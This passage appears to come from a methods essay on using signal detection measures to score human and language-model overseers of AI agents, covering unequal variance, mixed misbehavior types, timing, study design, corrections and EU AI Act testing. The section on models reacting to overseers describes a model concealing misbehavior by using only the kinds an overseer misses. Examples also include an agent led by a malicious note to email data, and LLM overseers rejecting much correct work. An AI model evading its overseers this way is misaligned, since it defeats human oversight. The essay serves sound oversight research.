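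The last column shows d_a, a measure of sensitivity that allows for the slope. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

The part in square brackets is the height of the line where z(F) is 0, which is 1.6 in every row. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, defines s in the same way but prints the formula incorrectly, multiplying z(H), rather than z(F), by s. In the example, that version would give 2.2 at the strictest threshold and 1.4 at the most lenient.

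The other common fix is to use the AUC, which requires no assumption about widths if the researcher has enough points on the ROC curve. In this example, the AUC is about 0.89 wherever the threshold is. But it doesn't show the shape of the ROC curve, which matters when the audit budget is small. In the earlier example, 100 audits among 10,000 actions found 14 of the 50 misbehaviors under the equal-width model with a d′ of 1.77. The wider misbehavior curve in this example gives almost the same AUC, but 100 audits would find about 19 because more of the misbehaviors look blatant.

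Unequal widths can also affect meta-d′, which measures how much of the evidence behind a verdict informs the confidence rating. When *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* applied it to language models answering questions, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ ranked the models in almost the same order as their slopes did (a rank correlation of 0.95). Meta-d′ requires a yes/no decision, which the models had not made, so the ratio reflected the widths of the curves and not self-knowledge.

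### What slope do human overseers have?

No study of people overseeing language models appears to have published a slope. Many studies record only a yes or no, which gives a single point, and a slope can't be estimated from one point. Berger and colleagues assume equal variance when they score people who accept or reject AI advice.

Results from other detectors suggest that a slope of 1 would be unusual. Cacioli had three small language models answer factual questions, treating a correct answer as the signal and the probability the model gave to its own answer as the strength of evidence. The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, so the evidence was 1.2 to 1.9 times as spread out for correct answers as for incorrect ones. When people try to recognize things they have seen before, the slope is usually about 0.80. These slopes are only reference points, because neither task involves checking somebody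 else's work.

Baggage screening is closer to overseeing language models. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked 31 security officers to change how readily they flagged bags. When the officers flagged bags more readily, their d′ fell, both for prohibited items they knew from training and for unfamiliar ones. The paper also cites studies of target prevalence in which d_a with a slope of 0.6 was more valid than d′.

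How much would a slope like that change the results of the approval study? The people using the ledger objected more readily than those using the conventional prompt, so the answer depends on the slope we assume:

| Assumed slope | d_a, conventional prompt | d_a, Cumulative Consent Ledger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.80 | 0.39 |
| 1 (same as d′) | 1.26 | 1.77 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 1.72 | 0.64 |
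| 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.63 | 0.78 |

If human overseers resemble baggage screeners, d′ understated the ledger's advantage by about a third. With a graded suspicion scale, the researchers could have roughly estimated the slope.

### When a study mixes several kinds of misbehavior

A wide misbehavior curve may mean that the study combined several kinds of misbehavior, some easier to spot than others. Allowing for the slope then corrects the calculation, but the result is still an average over the mix the researchers chose.

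Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, planted errors in clinical notes based on doctor-patient conversations, removing a fact from some notes and adding or altering one in others. The overseers were language models, not people. One, instructed to look for both missing information and unsupported claims, flagged 58.7% of the notes with added or altered content, 4.7% of the notes with omissions and 5.7% of the correct notes. Its d′ was therefore about 1.8 for added or altered content and about zero for omissions.

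The pooled d′ of this one judge could be almost anything between those two values:

| Omissions as a share of all errors | Pooled hit rate | Pooled d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 1.8 |
| 54% | 30% | 1.0 |
| 86% | 12% | 0.4 |
| All | 5% | −0.1 |

The two middle rows use the lowest and highest shares that Fox and colleagues cite from three human audits of AI-written notes. A buyer who trusted a test with only added and altered content would think the judge was reasonably good, but it would miss nearly nine in ten errors in notes like those in the last of these audits.

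Some omissions are also harder to detect than others. Fox and colleagues measured how often their best single-prompt judge scored a damaged note below the intact version, where guessing would give 50%. The judge did so 69% of the time when the fact was completely gone, but only 53% of the time when it still appeared elsewhere in the note.

People may not share this blind spot. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and a similar share of the factual errors. If they saw both kinds of error mixed together, a single false-alarm rate applies to both, so similar hit rates imply a similar d′. That makes the study the most informative human comparison available, although the physicians did a different task from the models.

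Other published human figures are harder to compare. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions in one study, and individual radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words in another. The missing words were easier to spot because the surrounding text revealed the gaps. Fox and colleagues report no false-alarm rates with these figures, so the range among radiologists may partly reflect different thresholds for reporting an error.

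The best fix is to report hit rates and d′ separately for each kind of misbehavior. An organization can then weight the hit rates by the mix it expects and reweight them when the mix changes. Separate figures also show which kind of misbehavior needs a different procedure. Fox and colleagues had models list the facts in a conversation and check the note for each one. A multi-step version caught 24.6% of omissions with 2.7% false alarms, and a single-prompt version caught 36.9% with 6.2%. Both have a d′ of about 1.2, so the single prompt seems to have flagged more readily, not discriminated better. Whether a checklist of facts would help human reviewers as much is unknown.

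### When nobody agrees on the right answer

The experimenter in a hearing test knows whether a tone was played, but in oversight someone has to decide what counts as misbehavior, and another person might decide differently. Yan's answer key, for instance, listed a call to the airport as overreach, but 88% of the reviewers approved it.

Turan measured this kind of disagreement on 125 agent actions, using three language-model personas as stand-ins for human reviewers. The personas' agreement had a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The personas' majority label matched Turan's own on 74% of the actions. Many of the actions were deliberately ambiguous, so people reviewing ordinary work might agree more often.

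An overseer's score can depend more on the choice of answer key than on the overseer's skill. The cautious persona labeled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. An overseer who flagged exactly the 80 actions that the cautious persona labeled risky would score perfectly on that persona's key. On the pragmatic persona's key, at least 42 of those flags would be false alarms, a false-alarm rate of at least 48%.

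When misbehavior is rare, even a few mistakes in the key can greatly distort an overseer's score. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are misbehavior, and an overseer catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. If the key wrongly marks 1% of the acceptable actions as misbehavior, it adds 99 harmless actions to the 100 real cases. The overseer flags 90 of the real cases and about 10 of the harmless ones, so the measured hit rate is 50% and d′ drops to 1.3. This assumes that the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. If both overlook the same problems, the errors in the key can instead make the overseer look better than they are.

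Even answer keys written by experts can contain errors. When Fox and colleagues had language models compare 98 clinician-written notes with the conversations behind them, the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note. A written definition of misbehavior may help. Without written rules, two models grading the seriousness of each missing fact agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.18), while two models with written rules reached 0.66. The second comparison used different models and different items, so the rules may explain only part of the higher agreement.

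### Fuzzy signal detection

Some disagreement remains even with careful definitions, because some items are borderline. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, propose giving each item a degree of "signal", s, between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the slope), instead of assigning it to one of two categories. Their main example is air traffic control. Regulations define a conflict as two aircraft coming within five nautical miles, yet controllers also worry about aircraft eight miles apart. On their illustrative scale, a collision has a value of 1, a separation of five miles 0.90, and ten miles 0.50.

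The overseer's response also gets a value, r, from 0 for no objection to 1 for a firm one. Each item then counts partly towards several outcomes:

- Hit = the smaller of s and r
- Miss = s − r, or 0 if r is larger
- False alarm = r − s, or 0 if s is larger
- Correct rejection = the smaller of 1 − s and 1 − r

Suppose an agent deploys code without running the tests. A panel rates this as misbehavior to a degree of 0.8, and the overseer objects with a strength of 0.9. The item counts as 0.8 of a hit and 0.1 of a false alarm, because the objection was slightly too strong. The remaining 0.1 is a correct rejection. The table adds two more invented items:

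| Action | s | r | Hit | Miss | False alarm | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys untested code | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Installs an unfamiliar package | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Reads a public file | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The hit rate is total hits divided by the total of s, or 0.9/1.2 = 75%. The false-alarm rate is total false alarms divided by the total of 1 − s, or 0.3/1.8 = 17%. The usual formula then gives a d′ of 1.6. If every s and r is either 0 or 1, the method reduces to ordinary signal detection.

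The method is weakest in its choice of scales, because it assumes that a response of 0.8 is exactly right for an item with an s of 0.8. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that if this assumption is doubtful, the scores should not be compared with those from other systems. Approval prompts add another problem because the overseer can only approve or deny. Denying an item with an s of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a false alarm, so even an ideal overseer gets an imperfect score.

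If four out of five reviewers object to an action, it may be a mild violation, or it may be a serious one that the fifth reviewer overlooked. Fuzzy scoring suits only the first case, where the vote reflects the degree of misbehavior. In the second case, the item has a right answer, and the researcher should investigate until they find it. For most oversight studies, it is probably enough to take the simpler approach of calculating the results with and without the contested items and, where reviewers' standards differ, using each reviewer's answer key.

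### Objecting for the wrong reason, or too late

The basic model assumes the overseer looks at each item once and then gives a verdict. But an agent's run may last dozens of steps, and the overseer can object at any point. Suppose an agent reads a malicious note at step 4, copies raw invoice rows into a file at step 6, and emails the file at step 12. An overseer who objects at step 8 because of the copied rows has prevented a leak. One who objects at step 13 has detected the misbehavior too late to prevent the leak, and one who objects at step 2 to a harmless search hasn't detected any misbehavior. If the researcher scores whole runs, all three objections count as hits.

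Hits for the wrong reason are most common when overseers object readily. Suppose an overseer recognizes the actual violation in 45% of bad runs and also objects to something harmless in 20% of all runs. Among the 55% of bad runs where they overlook the violation, they will still flag about one in five. The expected hit rate is 45% + 55% × 20% = 56%, so about a fifth of the hits are accidental.

Overseers can reject a bad recommendation for the wrong reason, and asking them what they object to reveals these accidental hits. *Beyond Accuracy*, whose overseers were language models, counted a hit as a "right-reason hit" only if the model named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. Of all hits, 98.1% passed this test. This is reassuring because the models also rejected so much correct work that they could have caught many bad recommendations by accident.

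The right-reason hit rate should be reported next to the ordinary hit rate but shouldn't replace it in the formula for d′. Any objection to an acceptable run can count as a false alarm, but only an objection to the actual violation counts as a right-reason hit. Calculating d′ from these two rates would therefore make overseers look worse than they are, and could even produce a negative d′ for someone who finds real violations.

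To account for timing, researchers can set a window for each bad run that opens when the first evidence of misbehavior appears and closes at the last step at which stopping the agent would prevent the harm. The share of violations flagged inside this window, together with the share of harmless runs interrupted, measures prevention better than a hit rate for whole runs. The steps within a run are not independent trials, since an overseer who trusted the agent at step 5 will probably trust it at step 6. Statistical tests should therefore treat the run as the unit, even if the overseer made a decision at every step.

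### Scoring the damage prevented

An overseer can also object for the right reason and in time, but respond in a way that doesn't help. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures this by replaying the agent's run after the overseer has stepped in. The overseers in the experiment are language models, and the agents make mistakes but do not try to deceive anyone.

The agents work in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor sees the run so far and either lets the agent proceed or replaces the action. The supervisor can intervene only once per run and doesn't know whether the run will fail. After an intervention, the researchers restore the simulation to that moment and let the agent continue five times from the replacement action and, as a placebo,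 five times from its original action. The supervisor's score is the difference between the two success rates.

The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover without help. When the researchers restarted failed runs at a random step with the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, they could have credited those successes to the overseer.

Canale and Soulis tested five supervisors on 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. The "net score" covers all 87 runs and subtracts five points for every interruption:

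| Supervisor (a language model) | Failing runs interrupted (of 62) | Successful runs interrupted (of 25) | Gain in success on failing runs (points) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 2 | 45.5 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 3 | 43.5 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 1 | 35.5 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 8 | 32.9 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 3 | 30.6 | 18.1 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol have the same hits and false alarms, so they have the same d′ and c. But DeepSeek's interventions raised the success rate by 13 points more than GPT-6.1 Sol's did. Gemini missed three failing runs that other supervisors interrupted, but its interventions helped the most on average.

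GPT-6.1 Sol's weakness seems to have been how and when it intervened. In 81% of the failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, often early on, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. When Canale and Soulis showed it complete runs and told it that they had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it intervened live. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but none of the three other models tested both ways showed a clear gap. Being good at explaining a failure afterwards therefore doesn't guarantee being good at preventing one.

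An outcome score is the better guide if the aim is to prevent harm, but it can't replace hits and false alarms. A low score could mean that the overseer noticed nothing, chose a poor remedy, or supervised an agent that was too weak to benefit from a good one. The score also depends on how much harm an interruption does, and in this simulation, interrupting a successful run did almost none beyond the researchers' five-point penalty. The method needs an environment that researchers can restore exactly, which rules out most real work. The same replay could score human supervisors in a simulation, though each would have to make many decisions, since a run here had 17 decision points on average.

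### When the model reacts to the overseer

Unlike a tumor on a radiologist's scan, a language model might in effect change how its output looks to suit the person checking it. This could happen because training rewarded outputs that got past reviewers, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, or because the model is deliberately trying to avoid detection. The distance between the two distributions then depends on the model as much as on the person.

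Suppose a study plants equal numbers of blatant, moderate and subtle misbehaviors, and the overseer catches 90%, 60% and 20% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The pooled hit rate is 57% and the pooled d′ is 1.45. A model that has learned which kind the overseer misses most will use only the subtle kind. The hit rate then falls to 20% and d′ to 0.44, although the overseer's skill has not changed. The overseer could return to a hit rate of 57% by becoming stricter, but would then refuse about 39% of acceptable work. A model could also lower d′ by making its harmless actions look more suspicious.

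A d′ therefore measures how well a particular overseer judges a particular model, and a report should name both. It may not apply to the next version of the same model. The near-perfect hit rates in *Beyond Accuracy*, for example, are for errors that were not concealed, and the study doesn't show how overseers would do on concealed ones. To learn how well overseers would catch a model that hides its misbehavior, researchers have to test them on examples that somebody has tried hard to hide. Even then, the result will probably be too optimistic, since a future model may hide its misbehavior better.

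### Is d′ still useful within one experiment?

One could reply that the assumptions behind d′ never needed to be literally true. Cacioli calls the application of signal detection theory to language models "functional, not literal", meaning that it separates two aspects of performance but doesn't explain how the model works. Someone who takes the same view of human overseers can use d′ to summarize one experiment without believing that overseers' suspicion is normally distributed.

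The case for these measures is strongest when two groups judge the same items, from the same model, against the same answer key. In the approval study, every interface had the same share of subtle violations and the same mistakes, if any, in the answer key. These problems affect the size of each d′, but they are unlikely to explain why one group did better than another.

Unequal variance doesn't cancel out in this way, because the groups used different thresholds. The ledger scores higher than the conventional prompt at every slope below about 2.7, so the ranking would change only if acceptable requests varied nearly three times as much in suspicion as unsafe ones. Cacioli found the opposite in language models, and the figures for recognition memory and baggage screening are also far from 2.7. Chance is still a much more plausible explanation for the difference than unequal variance.

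The reply fails when someone applies a d′ outside its experiment. A company might use the d′ of 1.77 for people with the ledger to predict how many violations its own staff will catch. That prediction requires the same mix of violations, the same standard of misbehavior, a similar model and a known slope. A mistake about any one of these could affect the prediction more than the difference between the two interfaces.

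## How should an oversight study be designed and reported?

A study that copied real working conditions would show overseers mostly harmless items. If misbehavior makes up 1% of items, 500 trials contain five misbehaviors. An overseer who catches four has a hit rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 96%. If the false-alarm rate is exactly 10%, those limits correspond to a d′ of about 1.0 and 3.1, a range too wide to distinguish a mediocre overseer from an excellent one.

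These are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples. The textbook "plus or minus" formula would give 45% to 115%. The table shows how the interval narrows for an overseer who keeps catching 80%:

| Misbehaviors judged | Caught | 95% interval | Trials needed at 1% prevalence | Trials needed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% | 500 | 10 |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 2,000 | 40 |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 5,000 | 100 |
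| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 10,000 | 200 |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 20,000 | 400 |

Adding acceptable items narrows only the interval for the false-alarm rate. At the ledger group's median of 33 seconds per decision, 10,000 trials would take about 92 hours, and 200 trials would take less than two hours.

### Getting enough misbehavior into the study

Most researchers include more misbehavior than people would meet at work. Half of the requests in the approval study were violations, and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's permission study were overreach. If the overseer's threshold is neutral, the number of trials needed for a given precision in d′ is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is prevalence. Compared with a study at 50% prevalence, one at 25% needs a third more trials, one at 10% needs 2.8 times as many, and one at 1% needs 25 times as many. Raising prevalence from 25% to 50% therefore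 improves precision only a little. High prevalence also makes a study less realistic, because people who keep finding violations will probably object more readily than they would at work.

Long sessions with rare targets avoid that problem. They are practical in visual search, where a trial takes a few seconds, but 92 hours of approval prompts would exhaust volunteers, and only one or two very patient people would finish. The method is realistic only for people who already review continuously as their job. A researcher could plant the misbehaviors in several weeks of their ordinary work.

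Researchers can also spread the rare targets over many people. If 100 overseers each judge 100 items, and one item in 100 is misbehavior, each session lasts under an hour and the study still contains about 100 misbehaviors. The number of misbehaviors per person should vary at random, because people who learn that there is exactly one will stop looking after finding it. This design gives a usable hit rate for the group but not for any individual. It also replaces a few experienced reviewers with many newcomers, who have no time to learn how rare misbehavior is.

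A study can also deliberately vary prevalence. Suppose 50 overseers each judge a block of 100 items, half of them misbehavior, and a block of 200 items with only four misbehaviors. In the first block, they catch 80% of the misbehaviors and have a false-alarm rate of 15%, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. In the second, the false-alarm rate drops to 4%. If sensitivity has stayed the same, the hit rate should be about 55%. Together, the overseers judge 200 misbehaviors in the rare block, which is enough to check that prediction. The sudden change between blocks is unrealistic, and people carry expectations over from one block to the next, so half the overseers should do the rare block first. Landy adds that observers can adjust to a new prevalence only if the researcher states it or gives them enough trials to experience it.

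A prevalence of 20% to 25% seems a sensible default for comparing two interfaces. A study that has to predict performance at work also needs a block of trials with low prevalence.

### Rates of 0 and 1

An overseer who catches all six misbehaviors in a session has a hit rate of 1. Since z(1) is infinite, so is d′. The log-linear correction prevents this by adding half a trial to each of the four cells:

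H = (hits + 0.5) / (misbehaviors + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (acceptable items + 1)

*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compares the log-linear correction with an older one that changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. In simulations, the log-linear estimates were usually closer to the true d′ and always underestimated it, while the older rule could err in either direction. Both rules did worst when the simulated observer's threshold was far from neutral. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the older rule gave an average d′ of only 0.56. An overseer who approves or refuses nearly everything is therefore hard to score accurately under either rule.

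Researchers should apply the log-linear correction to everyone, because correcting only the perfect scores treats some people's data differently. With larger counts it hardly matters. In Landy's example with 60 trials of each kind, it lowers d′ from 1.169 to 1.147. With small counts, it largely determines the result:

| Trials of each kind | Corrected d′ of a perfect overseer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 |
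| 6 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 5.2 |

Someone with a perfect record on six trials of each kind scores 2.9, or 2.3 with one false alarm. Someone who makes three misses and three false alarms in 100 trials of each kind scores 3.6. The second person scores higher but might well be the worse overseer, so corrected scores from studies of different lengths are not comparable.

Short studies can also make people look better than they are. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, simulated 5,000 experiments in which everyone had a true d′ of 2.56, but half did 20 trials of each kind and half did 80. With a version of the older correction, the estimated d′ was significantly higher in the short condition in 8.8% of the experiments, although chance alone should have produced that result in only 2.5%. Miller suggests that 50 to 100 trials of each kind are probably enough if d′ is below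 3, but that a d′ near 5 may need up to 1,000.

Graded ratings reduce the need for corrections. If no acceptable item received the most suspicious rating, a researcher can merge that rating with the next one instead of adding half a false alarm to the count, which is the correction Hautus recommends.

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected only two judgments from each person. They had 786 people chat in groups of three, some of which included AI agents posing as people, and then say whether each teammate was human or AI. The pooled d′ was 0.12, with an interval that included zero. The researchers also calculated a d′ for each person, found an average of −0.01, and concluded that there was no skilled minority. But someone who judged one AI and one human can only have a corrected d′ of −1.3,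 0 or 1.3, and people who guess will sometimes get both right. The average would have risen if many people had been skilled, but two judgments cannot show whether a particular person was.

### Repeated people and repeated items

The interval formulas above assume that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same person or about the same item are correlated. A suspicious person flags more of everything, and if one overseer misjudges an item, others probably will too.

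Researchers often allow for the first problem but overlook the second, which can be larger. In Yan's permission study, the 34 people who had to approve every action denied 142 of 238 overreach actions. If those decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the hit rate would be 53% to 66%. But the 238 decisions concerned only seven actions. People denied the call to the airport 12% of the time and the public post about the user's trip 79% of the time. Treating the seven actions as a sample of the overreach an agent might attempt gives an interval of roughly 40% to 80%. The airport call accounts for most of that width, but with only seven items, one unusual item can widen the interval that much. The share of participants who resolved each silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* varied just as much, from 8% to 75%.

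Adding more items would have narrowed the wider interval, even if each person saw only a random selection of them, but recruiting more people would not have narrowed it much.

### Estimating d′ and c with a regression

A probit regression predicts the chance of a yes/no response from a sum of terms, using the bell curve to turn the sum into a probability. As *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* explains, it is equivalent to the signal detection model. For an overseer,

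Chance of a flag = Φ(−c + d′ × x)

where x is +½ for misbehavior and −½ for an acceptable item. For misbehaviors this gives z(H) = −c + d′/2, and for acceptable items z(F) = −c − d′/2. Subtracting the second from the first leaves d′, and averaging the two leaves −c, as in the ordinary formulas.

The regression can then take in whatever else might matter. To compare two interfaces, a researcher adds a variable I, which is 0 for the conventional prompt and 1 for the ledger:

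Chance of a flag = Φ(−c + d′ × x + g × I + h × x × I)

Here g is the fall in the criterion and h is the rise in sensitivity. The pooled counts from the approval study give g = 0.57 and h = 0.52, the same changes as before, but the regression also gives an interval for each.

A mixed-effects version adds three terms. One lets each person be more or less ready to flag, another lets each person's sensitivity differ, and the third lets each item look more or less suspicious than others of its kind. The model estimates how much people and items vary and widens the intervals accordingly. It also pulls extreme individual estimates towards the average, more strongly for people who did few trials, so the estimate for someone who caught all six misbehaviors no longer depends on an arbitrary half-trial correction.

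Hossain and colleagues used a closely related logistic model, which usually gives nearly the same answers. It allowed approval rates to vary by person and scenario, but had no term for differences in how well people could tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones.

Averaging, pooling and mixed models can give three different values of d′ for the same people. Suppose every overseer has a d′ of 2, but their thresholds vary with a standard deviation of 0.75. Pooling their counts mixes strict and lenient people, which stretches both distributions:

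Pooled d′ = individual d′ / √(1 + 0.75²) = 2 / 1.25 = 1.6

Averaging individual scores avoids the stretching but introduces bias from the correction. If everyone judged six items of each kind with a neutral threshold, the average corrected d′ would be about 1.8, although each person's true value is 2. A simple average also gives someone with 12 trials as much weight as someone with 200. A suitable mixed model is designed to estimate the true value of 2.

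Variation between items has a similar effect. A model that accounts for this variation separately leaves it out of the spread in suspicion, so it gives a larger d′ than the plain formula. Researchers should report how they calculated d′, and anyone comparing studies should recalculate it in the same way from the four counts.

### What overseers should know

The instructions should define misbehavior, with examples, and explain what happens after a flag. They should also state how bad each type of error is, because overseers who have to guess will guess differently.

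If a study includes a higher proportion of violations than real work does, keeping the real costs can lead an ideal overseer to refuse many more acceptable requests. Suppose that 1% of requests are violations at work and that a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms. An ideal overseer then refuses a request when the evidence ratio exceeds 99/50, or about 2. In a study where 20% of requests are violations, the same costs would lower that threshold to 4/50, and an ideal overseer with a d′ of 1.8 would refuse about 69% of acceptable requests. Deducting two points for a miss and one for a false alarm brings the threshold back to 2. Landy reports that people usually move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough, and that prevalence and costs don't always combine as the theory predicts.

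Feedback after each trial belongs in the practice session, because during the test it would teach people the study's prevalence.

Warning participants that misbehavior may occur changes what a study measures. Yan and colleagues told their participants only that they would be working with other participants. People identified 32% of the AI agents and wrongly called 28% of the humans AI. The researchers acknowledge that an explicit warning might have changed the result. Participants had little reason to be suspicious until the final questions, which is the right test for undisclosed AI on social media. Overseers usually know that checking is their job, so researchers studying them should normally tell them that some items may be bad, but say how many only if real overseers would know.

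### Choosing the main score in advance

A researcher who chooses a score after seeing the results can choose which interface looks better. At 1% prevalence, for example, the conventional prompt had the higher accuracy and the ledger had the higher d′. Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting data, prevents this. The main score would normally be the difference in d′, reported with both rates, for a comparison of interfaces, expected cost for a decision about deployment, and recall at budget for a team with limited time. The plan should also specify which participants to exclude, how to treat "not sure" answers, and which confidence ratings count as high.

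Yan's study preregistered its outcomes, exclusions and correction for multiple comparisons. It kept blocking overreach and completing required actions as separate outcomes, so that a change in one could not hide a change in the other. It did not preregister a margin, the largest difference that would still count as "no worse", so Yan did not claim that the designs were equally good at letting required actions through.

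Such claims need large samples. Hossain and colleagues, with 120 acceptable requests per interface, could not establish that the ledger kept the rate of legitimate approvals within five percentage points of the log's. With true false-alarm rates of 14% on both interfaces, a study would need about 760 acceptable requests per interface to have an 80% chance of showing this, even if all decisions were independent.

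### A reporting table

Suppose 50 security staff each judge 40 requests from an agent, eight of which are violations. They approve or refuse each request and state the chance, from 0 to 100%, that it is a violation. All figures below are invented. The intervals treat the 2,000 decisions as 1,000 independent ones to allow roughly for correlation between decisions by the same person or about the same request. A real study would use estimates from a mixed model instead.

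| What to report | Invented study |
|---|---|
| Hits and misses | 280 and 120 |
| False alarms and correct rejections | 160 and 1,440 |
| Prevalence in the study | 20% |
| Prevalence expected in use | 1% |
| Hit rate (95% interval) | 70% (63% to 76%) |
| False-alarm rate (95% interval) | 10% (8% to 12%) |
| d′, from pooled counts (95% interval) | 1.80 (1.59 to 2.02) |
| c, from pooled counts (95% interval) | 0.38 (0.27 to 0.49) |
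| Positive predictive value in the study, and expected in use | 64%, and 7% |
| Recall if the budget is 5% of requests in use | 54% (random choice 5%, perfect ranking 100%) |
| Average stated chance of a violation: hits, misses | 78%, 21% |
| Average stated chance of a violation: false alarms, correct rejections | 64%, 11% |
| Approvals with a stated chance of 10% or less | 38 of 120 misses, 1,010 of 1,440 correct rejections |
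| Brier score, and gain over a constant | .117, and 27% (at most 42% with this d′) |
| Median time per decision | 34 seconds |

The four counts matter most, because readers can calculate both rates, d′, c and nearly every other score from them. If staff kept the same threshold at work, they would catch 70 of the 100 violations in 10,000 requests and refuse 990 acceptable requests, so about one refusal in 15 would be justified. The study can't show whether they would keep that threshold, which is a reason to add a block with rare violations.

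To calculate recall at budget, the researcher uses the stated probabilities to find the cutoff at which 1% of the hit rate plus 99% of the false-alarm rate equals the 5% budget. That cutoff flags about 72 of the study's 1,600 acceptable requests, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. With a 1% budget, the cutoff would flag only about a dozen, and the estimate would be very unreliable.

Alongside the table, researchers should name the language model and its version, say who wrote the answer key, and quote the instructions and the stated costs. If the study included several kinds of misbehavior, each needs its own row of hits and misses. Publishing the individual decisions, without names, lets others fit a different statistical model.

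### Testing oversight under the EU AI Act

A company may soon need such results to show that it meets the AI Act's oversight requirement for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Langer and colleagues contrast checklists with empirical tests of compliance and expect practice to fall somewhere between the two. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer.

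Their main worry about checklists is that a company can tick every box and still have ineffective overseers. Requirements about skills, training or shift length could also be added indefinitely. Empirical tests need people who know how to run behavioral studies, and it often takes several studies to reach a reliable conclusion. It is also unclear whether a company would have to repeat the test after each system update or change of staff.

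Both approaches lack a standard to test against. Article 14 of the Act says that overseers should remain aware of their tendency to trust AI output too much, but does not say how to measure that awareness. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify it afterwards as the best one possible.

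Signal detection measures could fill part of this gap. A standard could set a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate on an agreed set of test cases, and require the company to state its test plan beforehand. The test set would also have to be large enough, since catching 80 of 100 misbehaviors is only just enough to demonstrate a hit rate above 70%. A small business may struggle to build 100 realistic cases. A regulator would still have to choose the minimum hit rate, which depends on how much harm each kind of error does in that setting.

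Companies have more time to prepare for the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the schedule in July. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

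The delay is partly meant to allow time for technical standards. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by August 2025, but they missed that deadline. The standards are voluntary, though the Commission expects companies to use them to decide what to do and authorities to use them to decide what to check. How many companies run a study like the one in the table will depend on whether the standards require evidence that overseers catch errors, or only evidence of training and a stop button.
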